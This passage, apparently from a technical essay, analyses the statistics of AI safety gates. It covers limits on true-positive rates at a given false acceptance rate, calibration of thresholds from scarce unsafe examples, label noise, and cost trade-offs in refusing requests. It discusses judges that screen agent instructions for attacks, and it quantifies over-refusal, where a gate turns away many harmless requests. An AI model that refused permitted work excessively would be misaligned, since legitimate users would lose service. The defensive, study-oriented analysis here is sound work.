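$$\text{TPR}\,\ln\frac{\text{TPR}}{\delta} + (1-\text{TPR})\,\ln\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\delta} \;\le\; \text{KL}(P^+\|P^-).$$

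For bell curves, the KL divergence is Δ²/2. When Δ = 1 and δ = 0.1%, the TPR can be at most 12.7%. This bound is tighter than the one from total variation, but it falls slowly as δ shrinks.

Knowing the maximum likelihood ratio gives a much stricter limit. If no observation is more than M times as probable among safe items as among unsafe ones, then p⁺(x) ≤ M p⁻(x) everywhere, and summing over what the gate accepts gives

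$$\text{TPR} \le M\delta.$$

In the example with five signals, M is 40, and the best gate reaches this limit exactly for any δ up to 1%.

A cap can arise when some attackers imitate ordinary users perfectly. Suppose one in ten unsafe requests comes from such an attacker. The gate accepts these at the same rate as safe requests, so δ is at least a tenth of TPR, and M is at most 10. At a δ of 0.1%, the gate can accept at most 1% of safe requests, even if it rejects all the other unsafe requests.

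Bell curves have no cap, because e^(Δx − Δ²/2) grows without limit as x rises. The same fact caused trouble in privacy research. The original definition of differential privacy requires a cap on the ratio, and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that bell-shaped noise never satisfies it, which motivated a looser definition. The looser version allows a small excess η:

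$$\text{TPR} \le M\delta + \eta, \qquad \eta = \sum_x \max\bigl(p^+(x) - M p^-(x),\, 0\bigr).$$

The ratio may have no maximum and still have a finite average power. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, summarises the average of L^α over unsafe items:

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln \sum_x p^-(x)\,L(x)^\alpha.$$

TPR is the sum of φ(x) L(x) p⁻(x), where φ(x) is the gate's probability of accepting x. Hölder's inequality splits this sum into two factors:

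$$\text{TPR} \le \Bigl(\sum_x p^- L^\alpha\Bigr)^{1/\alpha} \Bigl(\sum_x p^- \varphi^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\Bigr)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Since φ is at most 1, the second sum is at most δ. This gives the Hölder–Rényi bound,

$$\text{TPR} \le C\,\delta^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}, \qquad C = e^{\beta D_\alpha}.$$

Scrivens bases an argument about self-improving systems on this bound. For bell curves, D_α is αΔ²/2. Scrivens chooses the order α = 1 + 2/Δ², which makes C equal to e (about 2.72) for every separation Δ. With Δ = 1, the order is 3 and β is 2/3, so TPR is at most 2.72% when δ is 0.1%. One appendix gives C as e^(Δ²/2) instead. That must be a mistake, because it would limit TPR to 1.65% in this example, which is less than the 1.83% the best gate achieves.

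Any order above 1 gives a valid bound, so we can pick the one that gives the lowest limit at our δ. At a δ of 0.1%, the best order is about 3.7, which lowers the limit to 2.50%.

The bounds compare as follows for two bell curves with a separation of 1:

| Bound | What it requires | Limit on TPR at δ = 0.1% | Limit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact frontier | both distributions | 1.83% | 0.0087% |
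| Hölder–Rényi, best order | Rényi divergences of all orders | 2.50% | 0.012% |
| Hölder–Rényi, order 3 | one Rényi divergence | 2.72% | 0.027% |
| Kullback–Leibler | average of ln L over safe items | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| Total variation | largest gap in probability | 38.4% | 38.3% |
| Capped ratio | maximum of L | none | none |

Which bound is tighter depends on δ. At δ = 30.9%, total variation gives the exact answer, while the Hölder–Rényi bound of order 3 allows a TPR above 100%. At low δ, the gate accepts only the few observations with the highest ratios. Total variation contains almost no information about those observations, whereas a high power of L gives them most of the weight.

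### One inequality behind all the bounds

Mullhaupt and Peng (2025), in *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences*, derive these limits from a single result. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. Under full overlap, the f-divergence D_f is the average of f(L) over unsafe items. Every gate then satisfies

$$\delta\, f\!\left(\frac{\text{TPR}}{\delta}\right) + (1-\delta)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\delta}\right) \;\le\; D_f(P^+\|P^-).$$

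The proof splits the unsafe items into those the gate accepts and those it rejects. The average likelihood ratio is TPR/δ in the accepted group and (1 − TPR)/(1 − δ) in the rejected group. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function, and applying this to each group gives the two terms on the left.

Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler bound, and f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation bound. f(t) = t^α − 1 gives a slightly sharper form of the Hölder–Rényi bound that also counts the rejected items. Other choices give new limits. With Δ = 1 and δ = 0.1%, the squared Hellinger distance (which compares the square roots of the two densities) limits the TPR to 24.8%, and the chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², limits it to 4.2%.

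The choice f(t) = max(t − M, 0) gives the same line as the looser privacy definition, TPR ≤ Mδ + η. Mullhaupt and Peng prove that each of these lines touches the frontier and that together they trace all of it, so an owner who knew η for every M would know the whole frontier. At a separation of 1, for example, the line with M = 13.3 and η = 0.50% touches the frontier at a δ of 0.1%, where both give a TPR of 1.83%. Because the lines reach the frontier, the general inequality can't be improved, and any looseness in a particular bound comes from summarising the populations in one number.

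The overlap also gives a minimum for the best gate's TPR. Let ρ be the sum of √(p⁺(x) p⁻(x)) over all observations, which is 1 for identical populations and 0 for populations that never overlap. Then the best gate rejects at most ρ²/(4δ) of safe items. For bell curves with a separation of 4, this guarantees a TPR of at least 54% at a δ of 1%. The true figure is 95%, so the guarantee is loose, but an owner could still use it to establish that a gate is worth building.

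### What happens as δ approaches zero

Under full overlap, TPR must fall to zero as δ does. To see this, take any number M and separate the accepted items with ratios above M from the rest:

$$\text{TPR} \le M\delta + P^+(L > M).$$

Full overlap means that the ratio is finite for all safe items except a set of probability zero. We can therefore make the last term as small as we like by choosing a large M, then make Mδ small by reducing δ while holding M fixed.

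How fast TPR falls as δ shrinks depends on the highest likelihood ratios. If the likelihood ratio has a maximum, TPR eventually falls tenfold with each tenfold cut in δ. For bell curves, TPR falls more slowly. Cutting δ from 0.1% to 0.01% roughly halves TPR when the separation is 3 and divides it by 5.6 when the separation is 1.

When safe and unsafe requests overlap only partially, the frontier starts above a TPR of zero. Suppose a fifth of safe requests come from an internal test system that no attacker can reach. The gate can accept all of these at no risk, so the TPR is 20% when δ is zero. Mullhaupt and Peng show that a best gate always accepts essentially everything in the region where no unsafe items fall. If the scores of the remaining safe requests form a bell curve one standard deviation above the unsafe curve, a δ of 0.1% gives a TPR of 20% plus 0.8 × 1.83%, or 21.5%.

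The distinction matters less in practice than in the mathematics. Suppose that one unsafe request in 100,000 does come from the test system, through a stolen password. The populations now overlap fully, so TPR must go to zero as δ does. But the gate can still accept that fifth of safe requests at a δ of 0.001%. Two bell curves ten standard deviations apart also overlap fully, yet the best gate accepts over 99.9999% of safe items at a δ of one in a million. So we can't predict from full overlap alone how a gate will perform at the δ its owner has chosen. We also need to know how much the populations overlap among the safest-looking items.

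### Is the exponent β the best possible?

Scrivens claims that the exponent β in the Hölder–Rényi bound is the best possible. This means that, for a fixed order α and number D, no bound of the form C′δ^γ with γ greater than β holds for every pair of populations whose Rényi divergence of order α is at most D. The claim is true, but the proof doesn't establish it.

A correct proof can use the simplest populations possible, in which each item looks either good or bad. Suppose that safe items look good with probability TPR and unsafe items with probability δ, and that the gate accepts whatever looks good. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, use two-outcome distributions like these to find exactly which error rates a given Rényi divergence allows:

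$$\text{TPR}^{\alpha}\,\delta^{1-\alpha} + (1-\text{TPR})^{\alpha}(1-\delta)^{1-\alpha} \;\le\; e^{(\alpha-1)D}.$$

When δ is small, the second term on the left is close to 1. The highest allowed TPR is therefore close to

$$\bigl(e^{(\alpha-1)D} - 1\bigr)^{1/\alpha}\,\delta^{\beta}.$$

Bell curves with a separation of 1 have D = 1.5 at α = 3. For these values, a two-outcome pair reaches an acceptance rate of about 2.67 δ^(2/3) when δ is small, and the Hölder–Rényi bound is 2.72 δ^(2/3). At a δ of 0.1%, the pair reaches 2.68% and the bound is 2.72%. A bound with a larger exponent would fail for some pair once δ was small enough, whatever its constant.

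These examples use a different pair of populations for each δ, though. Scrivens's proof uses one fixed pair of bell curves, and for that pair larger exponents do work. Bell curves have a finite Rényi divergence of every order, so the Hölder–Rényi bound holds with any β below 1, at the price of a larger constant:

$$C = \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\right).$$

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.9, C is 90. At a δ of 0.1%, the resulting limit is 18%, which is worse than the order-3 limit of 2.7%, but it is better once δ is below about three in ten million. An exponent of exactly 1 would mean that the likelihood ratio has a maximum, which it doesn't for bell curves.

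In the appendix, Scrivens calculates that ln TPR / ln δ tends to 1 for the best gate on bell curves, and concludes that any exponent above β would contradict this gate's performance. That conclusion is backwards, because a limit of 1 means that TPR eventually falls faster than δ^β, which leaves room for a larger exponent. In the paper's own table, the ratio of logarithms at a separation of 1 and a δ of 10⁻¹² is 0.758, already above the β of 0.667.

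The error has little effect on Scrivens's main argument, which sums the bound over many decisions and requires only that the bound be valid. But it could mislead someone who takes the bound as an estimate of what the best gate achieves. At a separation of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the order-3 limit is about three times what the best gate achieves.

### Why a classifier gives only a lower bound

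The frontier is at least as high as any trained classifier's results. Poor results are hard to interpret, because the safe and unsafe populations may be similar or the classifier may be bad.

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) quantifies this ambiguity. Any classifier's error rate on an equal mixture of the two populations gives an estimate of TV that is never too high, apart from sampling error. The estimate falls short by exactly twice the classifier's excess error, which is its error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. But the excess error is unknown unless we already know the frontier.

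Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, construct two populations that a classifier appears unable to tell apart. The first is a twelve-dimensional bell curve. The second is the same except that 1% of its items come from a shifted bell curve. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 10,000 items from each. It scored 48.8% of one population and 48.5% of the other above the usual threshold of 0.5, which is no better than chance. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures differed clearly, at 0.13% and 0.75%.

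If the second population is the safe one, the classifier has a δ of 0.13% and a TPR of 0.75% at this threshold. Since the distributions are known, we can calculate that the highest possible TPR at this δ is 1.02%. The classifier therefore achieves about 74% of the maximum here, even though it looked useless at another threshold.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested classifiers on synthetic bell curves in 50 dimensions, where the formula also gives the frontier and Δ is the distance between the two centres. At Δ = 2, the best classifier had a δ of 18.5% and a TPR of 86.4%, against a frontier of 86.5%. At Δ = 0.5, it had a δ of 41.8% and a TPR of 54.7%, well below the frontier of 61.5%. At Δ = 1.5, its measured TPR was 77.8%, above the frontier of 76.7%. No gate can truly exceed the frontier, so the excess is presumably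 noise in the test.

Scrivens makes a mistake in the same paper when the populations are unknown. He tested eighteen classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steers a simulated robot. None met the paper's standard, and he concludes that the cause is overlap between the populations, not the choice of classifier. But the best result among the eighteen is only a lower bound on what a classifier could achieve, and his conclusion treats it as an upper bound.

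The conclusion can't be right for some of these classifiers. Their input was all 240 of the network's parameters, and a deterministic simulation with fixed random seeds produced the safety label. The same parameters therefore always get the same label, so the safe and unsafe populations don't overlap, and the frontier has a TPR of 100% at a δ of zero. One deep network fitted its 1,000 training examples perfectly but failed to learn the rule that separates the two populations. Over the test run, its false acceptance rates added up to 52 and its TPRs to 66, only about a quarter better than accepting at random. The populations may well overlap for the classifiers given only 13 summary features, but the failure of those classifiers doesn't establish that.

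Scrivens also reports separations between 0.059 and 0.091 for three other simulated robots. For bell curves of equal width, these separations would limit TPR to 0.14% at a δ of 0.1%, hardly better than chance. But two populations can differ greatly even when their means are close. Suppose changes spread evenly in every direction from a safe starting point, and only the larger ones are unsafe. Both populations then have the same mean and Δ is zero, yet a gate that measures the size of each change separates them perfectly.

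### Evidence for an upper bound

To show that the frontier is low, we need evidence about the observations themselves. The most direct evidence is identical observations with opposite labels. Ray's pairs of tool calls are a clear example, because the way they were built limits any judge that sees only the action to 50%, and we can work this out without training a judge.

The frequency of such matches determines the limit. Suppose we can pair safe items with unsafe ones so that each population is fully represented, and 70% of the pairs have identical observations. A gate treats both items in a matching pair alike, so its TPR can exceed δ by at most 30 percentage points, the share of pairs that don't match. Handwritten pairs prove that overlap is possible, but they don't show how often it occurs among real requests.

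Matching on 70% of pairs still allows a TPR of 30% at very low δ, because the remaining safe items could all be unmistakable. A limit that is useful at low δ has to cover the safest-looking items too. In the driver-warning system, for instance, engineers could take each situation the system observes and simulate many ways it might continue. Suppose that even the safest-looking situations turn dangerous at least once in 1,000 continuations, and that 5% of all situations are dangerous. Bayes' rule then caps the likelihood ratio:

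$$M = \frac{0.999}{0.001}\times\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 53.$$

At a δ of 0.1%, no gate with these observations could accept more than 5.3% of safe situations. This figure is only as accurate as the simulator, and it requires the one-in-1,000 minimum to hold for every situation, including rare ones.

Exact repeats are rare among written requests, and when the same text gets opposite labels, one labeller may have made a mistake. The disagreement is evidence of overlap only if both labels are correct, for example because two people sent the same question and used the answer differently.

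Mullhaupt and Peng suggest estimating an f-divergence from samples and using it to bound the best possible performance before fitting a classifier. This could help, but an estimate that is too low gives a ceiling that is too low, and estimators that train a function to tell the samples apart tend to underestimate the divergence when that function is poor. A valid upper bound on TPR needs an upper bound on the divergence, which samples can't provide without assumptions about the populations. For example, ten thousand safe and ten thousand unsafe requests, all different, could come from populations that overlap heavily or from populations that some undiscovered rule separates perfectly.

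## Setting the threshold from data

In practice, the owner of a gate has to set the threshold from labelled examples, and only the unsafe ones carry information about δ. The threshold chosen from them has to keep δ within its limit δ₀ on new unsafe items.

### Why the obvious threshold fails about half the time

Suppose we have 1,000 unsafe examples and a limit of 1%. If we lower the threshold until exactly 10 of them pass, the measured δ is 1%, which meets the limit, but the true δ is above 1% in 58% of samples. The threshold varies from sample to sample and is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and this method includes no safety margin to allow for that.

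Tong, Feng and Li (2016) ran this experiment in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using two bell curves two standard deviations apart and a limit of 5%. They drew 1,000 data sets and set a threshold on each so that the error rate measured on that data set was at most 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers kept the true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which measures the error rate on five separate parts of the data and averages the results, did no better, because the average is still an estimate and is about as likely to be too low as too high.

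### The umbrella algorithm

The remedy is to let fewer unsafe examples pass than the limit seems to allow. Tong and colleagues worked out how many fewer, in a procedure they call an umbrella algorithm because it covers any classifier that produces a score:

1. Split the unsafe examples at random into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on the first half together with the safe examples.
3. Use the classifier to score the second half. These are the calibration examples, and there are n of them. Rank them by score.
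4. Choose the number m of calibration examples that may pass, using the formula below.
5. Put the cut-off at the (m + 1)th highest score, and accept only items that score above it.

The formula bounds the chance that the finished gate breaks its limit:

$$P(\delta > \delta_0) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}\,\delta_0^{\,i}\,(1-\delta_0)^{n-i}.$$

To derive the formula, let t* be the score that a share δ₀ of the unsafe population exceeds. The gate breaks its limit only if its cut-off is below t*. Since the cut-off is the (m + 1)th highest calibration score, that happens only if at most m calibration examples score above t*. Each calibration example scores above t* with probability δ₀, independently of the others, so the chance that at most m do is the lower tail of a binomial distribution. If scores can tie, the true chance of breaking the limit may be smaller than the formula gives.

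With 1,000 calibration examples and a limit of 1%, the formula gives:

| Unsafe examples that pass | Chance that δ exceeds 1% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 58% |
| 9 | 46% |
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 2.9% |

For 95% confidence, only 4 of the 1,000 may pass.

This caution lowers the TPR the gate can reach. When m of n calibration examples pass, δ averages (m + 1)/(n + 1) over all the calibration sets we might have drawn, which is 0.5% here. For bell curves with a separation of 3, moving from a δ of 1% to 0.5% lowers the highest possible TPR from 75% to 66%. More calibration examples recover most of that loss. With 10,000, the algorithm lets 83 pass, δ averages 0.84%, and the highest possible TPR at that δ is 73%.

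The formula does not depend on the classifier or the shape of the two populations. The guarantee therefore holds even for a worthless score, but a gate built on one accepts safe items at about the same low rate as unsafe ones. The guarantee does assume that future unsafe items come from the same population as the calibration examples.

A single random split can give a poor result by chance, so Tong and colleagues also let users repeat the whole procedure on several splits and take a majority vote among the resulting gates. Their proof covers only a single split. The evidence for the vote comes from simulations, where voting kept the error rate under control and made TPR higher and less variable.

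### How many unsafe examples it takes

The strictest cut-off the algorithm can choose is the highest calibration score, so that no calibration example passes. The chance of breaking the limit is then (1 − δ₀)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%, which requires

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\delta_0)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{\delta_0}.$$

| Limit on δ | Fewest unsafe calibration examples |
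|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| one in a million | about 3 million |

(Tong and colleagues give the 59, but their next two figures are swapped. A 10% limit at 95% confidence takes 29 examples, and a 5% limit at 90% confidence takes 45.)

These examples come on top of the ones used for training, so an even split doubles the number of unsafe examples needed. No number of safe examples can replace them. Tong and colleagues had too few unsafe examples in one of their applications, which used historical data to predict which countries would see a state-led mass killing begin in the following year. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded a killing. Halving those leaves 30 for calibration, and the lowest limit that can be guaranteed with 30 at 90% confidence is 7.4%. They suggested a limit of 20%, at which their best classifier would correctly clear at least about 60% of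 the harmless cases.

Almost no gate can meet the last row of the table, which requires 3 million independent unsafe examples, all rejected. With 3,000 such examples, an owner can establish a δ of 0.1%, but must rely on assumptions, such as a bell-shaped distribution of scores, for anything lower.

### Conformal calibration: a guarantee on average

Luo and colleagues tuned their driver-warning system with far fewer examples than this, about 50 dangerous situations in most of their experiments. They used conformal calibration, which gives a weaker guarantee.

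Take n unsafe calibration examples and one new unsafe item. If all n + 1 come from the same population, the new item is equally likely to have any rank among them. A gate with its cut-off at the (m + 1)th highest calibration score accepts the new item only if it ranks in the top m + 1, so

$$P(\text{gate accepts the new unsafe item}) = \frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

Conformal calibration picks the largest m that keeps this within δ₀. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, it allows 9 to pass, while the umbrella algorithm allows 4. It needs at least 19 examples for a 5% limit, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, about a third of the numbers in the table above.

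This probability averages over calibration sets as well as new items, but an owner has only one calibration set. In the example, 46% of calibration sets produce a gate whose δ is above 1%, and one in twenty produces a δ above about 1.6%. Small calibration sets make δ vary much more. With 19 examples and a 5% limit, 38% of gates exceed the limit, and one in twenty has a δ above 14.6%.

Whether a guarantee that holds on average is good enough depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will face at most one collision, so they care about the chance that the system misses that one. They concede that a company with a large fleet may find the guarantee less reassuring. The owner of a safety gate is usually in the company's position, because one calibration set fixes the threshold for a great many decisions, and an unlucky calibration set affects all of them.

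In exchange, the average guarantee still holds under some dependence between items. Moments from the same drive, for example, aren't independent. But if each calibration example comes from a different randomly chosen drive, any single moment from a new drive is equally likely to take any rank among them. The bound therefore holds for each moment separately, though the misses may come in clusters.

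Luo and colleagues overstate the saving in examples. They write that a high-confidence guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to 1/δ₀², and they call the inequality behind this, Hoeffding's, the tightest possible up to constants. But Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the fact that rare errors vary less than common ones. At a 5% limit and 95% confidence, it gives 600 unsafe examples, while the binomial formula gives 59.

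They also prove a limit that deserves more attention. If a gate uses only the new item's rank among n unsafe examples, and its average guarantee has to hold for every possible population, then

$$\text{TPR} \le (n+1)\,\delta_0.$$

This ceiling is separate from the frontier and applies even when safe and unsafe items never overlap. With 99 unsafe examples and a 0.1% limit on false acceptances, no such gate can accept more than 10% of safe items. Accepting even that many requires randomisation, because a gate with a fixed cut-off accepts nothing.

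Ray ran into this problem when calibrating the 23 judges of AI agents' instructions. Splitting the 35 attack goals in two left 17 or 18 for calibration, fewer than the 19 that a 5% limit requires, so every judge's threshold blocked everything. At a 10% limit, the gate built on the Gemma-2-9B judge accepted 1% of the attacks and only 22% of the ordinary tasks. Ray's theorem for conformal calibration allows for this outcome. A shortage of unsafe examples usually produces a gate that formally meets its safety limit but accepts hardly anything.

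### Learning the score takes more data than setting the cut-off

*Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of the Neyman–Pearson approach in classification to Cannon and colleagues in 2002 and Scott and Nowak in 2005. This early work started from labelled samples and a fixed family of rules. It considered the rules whose measured error on one class stayed within a slightly relaxed limit, and picked the one with the best accuracy on the other class. In 2011 Rigollet and Tong set a stricter standard, which many later papers adopted. Under this standard, a method should keep the true δ within the limit with high probability, and its TPR should approach the best possible as the data grows.

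Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, show how fast a learned rule's TPR can approach that of the best rule in the same family, for the worst pair of populations. For most families the shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is now the number of safe examples and d, the family's VC dimension, measures how flexible the family is. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many safe examples.

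In a nested family, one of any two rules accepts everything the other does. Thresholds on a single score are an example. The shortfall then shrinks faster, at least as fast as d/n, because to choose between two rules we only need to know whether the extra region accepted by the looser one contains any safe items, and a single safe example from it is enough. If each rule accepts something that the other rejects, we have to compare two estimated shares of safe items, and such estimates fluctuate by about 1/√n.

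Kalan and Kpotufe first prove these rates for a known unsafe population. When that population is known only from samples, they allow the rule to exceed the limit by a small amount, so their result complements the binomial formula but does not replace it. For a gate, the result suggests using safe examples to learn how to rank items, since placing the cut-off on a finished ranking is easier.

### Reused data

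The umbrella algorithm's split looks wasteful when unsafe examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues give a case with 50 examples of each class, a 5% limit and 90% confidence. Calibration takes 45 of the unsafe examples, leaving 5 for training, and the resulting classifier had a TPR of 39%.

Using all 50 examples both to train the classifier and to set the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Training lowers the scores of the unsafe training examples more than the scores of unsafe items the classifier hasn't seen, so a cut-off based on those examples is too low. Wang and colleagues state that the umbrella guarantee fails in this case.

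Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, simulated cancer screening, where the "unsafe" error is to clear a patient who has cancer. The classifiers were weighted sums of a few measurements, with the weights and the threshold chosen from the same data. The limit on δ was 5%, but with six measurements, three of them pure noise, and 100 people in each class, δ averaged 10.6%. With 500 people in each class, it still averaged 6.8%.

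TPR averaged 55.9% in the smaller simulation, higher than the 46.6% that the best possible linear classifier reaches at a δ of 5%, because the false acceptance rate exceeded δ. An owner who reuses data can therefore expect unusually good figures at first, and then to see fresh unsafe examples pass much more often than the calibration examples did.

Applying a binomial correction to reused data doesn't solve the problem. Huang tried this with the aim of keeping δ within 10% in 90% of runs, but with six measurements and 100 people per class, it succeeded in 69%. A further correction raised the success rate to 89%. It repeatedly splits the data in half, learns the weights on one half, and compares the thresholds obtained from the two halves. The gap between them shows how optimistic the original threshold is. In the simulations with a 5% limit, this correction reduced the average δ from 10.6%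 to 6.0%, and TPR fell to 43.5%. The theory behind the correction applies to large samples, and Huang has no formal guarantee for small ones.

Wang and colleagues avoid the split in another way. Their method, eLDA, assumes that both populations follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations, and uses this to calculate how far off the threshold could be. In the case with 50 examples of each class, it had a TPR of 55% and an average δ of 3.1%. They also report that it controlled errors well on spam emails, whose features are far from bell-shaped.

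In Huang's results, however, eLDA met its target in only 77% to 82% of runs instead of 90%, even when the assumption held. In one scenario where the two classes had different spreads, it succeeded in 52% of runs with 100 people per class and in 17% with 500. More data made it worse, presumably because the threshold converged on the wrong value. The umbrella algorithm doesn't make this assumption, so splitting seems the better default whenever there are enough unsafe examples for it.

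In a milder form of reuse, an owner calibrates ten different classifiers on the same 1,000 unsafe examples and keeps the one that accepts the most safe items. Each gate has a 2.9% chance of breaking a 1% limit, so the chance that the chosen gate breaks it could be as high as 29%. The owner can keep that chance below 5% by letting each gate accept only 2 of the unsafe examples instead of 4, or can choose the classifier on other data and calibrate only that one.

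### Wrong labels

Labelling errors can raise or lower a gate's cut-off, depending on their direction. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies calibration sets in which some examples labelled "unsafe" are really safe. These mislabelled examples tend to have high scores, so they raise the cut-off.

In the paper's example, the scores of safe and unsafe cases follow two bell curves with means 2 standard deviations apart, and the limit on false acceptances is 5%. With clean labels, the correct cut-off is 1.645. If 15% of the examples labelled "unsafe" are actually safe, the cut-off rises to 2.52. The true false acceptance rate (δ) is then only 0.6%, and the share of safe cases accepted (TPR) drops from 64% to 30%.

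At lower limits the effect is drastic. Let w be the share of "unsafe" calibration examples that are really safe, and suppose they are typical of safe items. The gate accepts them at the rate TPR, so at least w × TPR of the calibration examples pass. Keeping that within the limit requires

$$\text{TPR} \le \frac{\delta_0}{w}.$$

Yao and colleagues cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world databases are wrong. If w is 5% and the limit is 0.1%, the gate can accept at most 2% of safe items, however good its score is. This low acceptance rate looks the same as one caused by heavy overlap between the populations or by a bad classifier.

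The labelling errors that matter are easy to find. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, the five highest-scoring "unsafe" examples determine the cut-off, and someone can check those by hand. The checker shouldn't judge an example safe just because it looks harmless, since the most convincing unsafe items do too. It is also prudent to lower n to allow for wrong labels further down the ranking. If up to 15% of the 1,000 might be safe, n should be 850, and only 3 examples may pass.

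Yao and colleagues instead estimate the gap between the δ measured on the noisy labels and the true δ, then lower the threshold to match. This requires an expert to supply a minimum for the share of wrong labels. If the minimum is too low, the gate is stricter than necessary, and if it is too high, δ can exceed the limit. Estimating the share from the data didn't work in their simulations. Even estimates that were right on average kept δ within the limit less often than intended.

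*Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) shows that we can't determine the rate of wrong labels from noisy data alone. If we assume that the safe population resembles the unsafe one slightly more than it really does, we can raise the assumed rate of wrong labels to compensate and still predict exactly the same data.

They avoid this by assuming that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of known features. They can then estimate the noise and the populations together, without an expert's figure. But their guarantee allows δ to exceed the limit by up to an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the total number of labelled examples. For 10,000 examples, 1/√n is 1%. An excess of that size may be tolerable with a limit of 5%, but the guarantee is of little use with a limit of 0.1%.

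Both methods assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class, not on what the item looks like. This excludes the most dangerous labelling error, where a labeller marks an unsafe item as safe because it looks safe. Such items never enter the unsafe calibration set. Suppose 2% of unsafe requests look so safe that the labeller marks them safe and the gate accepts them. Calibration on the other 98% may give a δ of 0.1%, but the true δ is about 2.1%.

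The calibration results would not reveal this. The owner would have to audit items the labeller marked as safe, preferably using information the labeller didn't have, such as what the requester did next. The risk is probably greatest when another classifier supplies the labels, since it may miss the same unsafe cases as the gate.

### Duplicated examples

The binomial formula assumes that calibration examples are drawn independently, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation of their algorithm. Collections of unsafe requests often violate this assumption because people build them by rephrasing a smaller set of originals.

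In an extreme case, the 1,000 unsafe examples are 50 requests with 20 versions each, and all versions of a request get the same score. At a 1% limit, the algorithm lets 4 of the 1,000 pass. Since versions pass or fail together, none of the 50 requests can pass. The chance that δ exceeds 1% is then 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, rather than the 2.9% the owner believes.

Duplicates show up as clusters of near-identical scores, especially near the cut-off, and as calibration results that change a great deal when the owner removes one source of examples. If copies also fall on both sides of the split between training and calibration data, the classifier has in effect trained on its calibration examples. The owner can prevent this by assigning all versions of a request to the same side. To remove duplicates within the calibration set, the owner can keep one version of each request, but that leaves at most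 50 calibration examples, which is too few even for a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

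## Choosing an operating point and reading reported accuracy

Every gate on the frontier is the best one at its false acceptance rate, so the lemma doesn't determine which one to use. The owner has to decide how many more safe items the gate may refuse in order to stop one more unsafe item. Judging that decision requires both error rates, but many published results give only one.

### A threshold from costs and the base rate

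Suppose that accepting an unsafe item costs c_A and rejecting a safe one costs c_R. For an item with observation x, accepting has an expected cost of c_A P(unsafe | x), and rejecting has an expected cost of c_R P(safe | x). By Bayes' rule, accepting costs no more than rejecting when

$$L(x) \;\ge\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{c_A}{c_R}.$$

The right-hand side serves as the threshold k in the lemma, so the gate with the lowest expected loss is always on the frontier. The losses from errors and the base rate then determine the false acceptance rate, so the owner doesn't set it directly.

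Take a service that gets a million requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, with bell-curve scores and a separation of 3. The last column gives the cost ratio c_A/c_R at which each gate is the cheapest:

| δ | Unsafe requests accepted per day | Safe requests refused per day | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 43,000 | 520 |
| 1% | 10 | 250,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 535,000 | 118,000 |

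Lowering δ from 10% to 1% stops 90 more unsafe requests a day, but the gate also refuses about 207,000 more safe ones, or 2,300 for each additional unsafe request stopped. That is probably a bad trade if the unsafe requests are for phishing emails, but it could easily be a good one if they are for help with a pathogen.

Because unsafe requests are rare, only about 1 refused request in 250 is unsafe, even at a δ of 1%. A reviewer who samples the refusals will find that almost all of them are harmless and may conclude that the gate is broken, though it catches 99% of unsafe requests.

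The base rate also changes which gate is cheapest. With the cost ratio held at 10,000:

| Base rate | Cheapest δ | Unsafe requests accepted per day | Safe requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.7% | 7 | 67,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 12 | 232,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.12% | 12 | 510,000 |

Unsafe requests become a hundred times as common from the first row to the last, but the number that get through less than doubles. Safe users bear most of the burden, because the gate refuses over half of their requests in the last row. An owner who can identify the accounts with the higher base rate can refuse fewer requests from the others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it assesses as higher risk.

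The consequences of the two errors can also vary from case to case. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops. Flagging legitimate work is therefore more disruptive in the second setting, which argues for a lower threshold there if the possible harm is equal.

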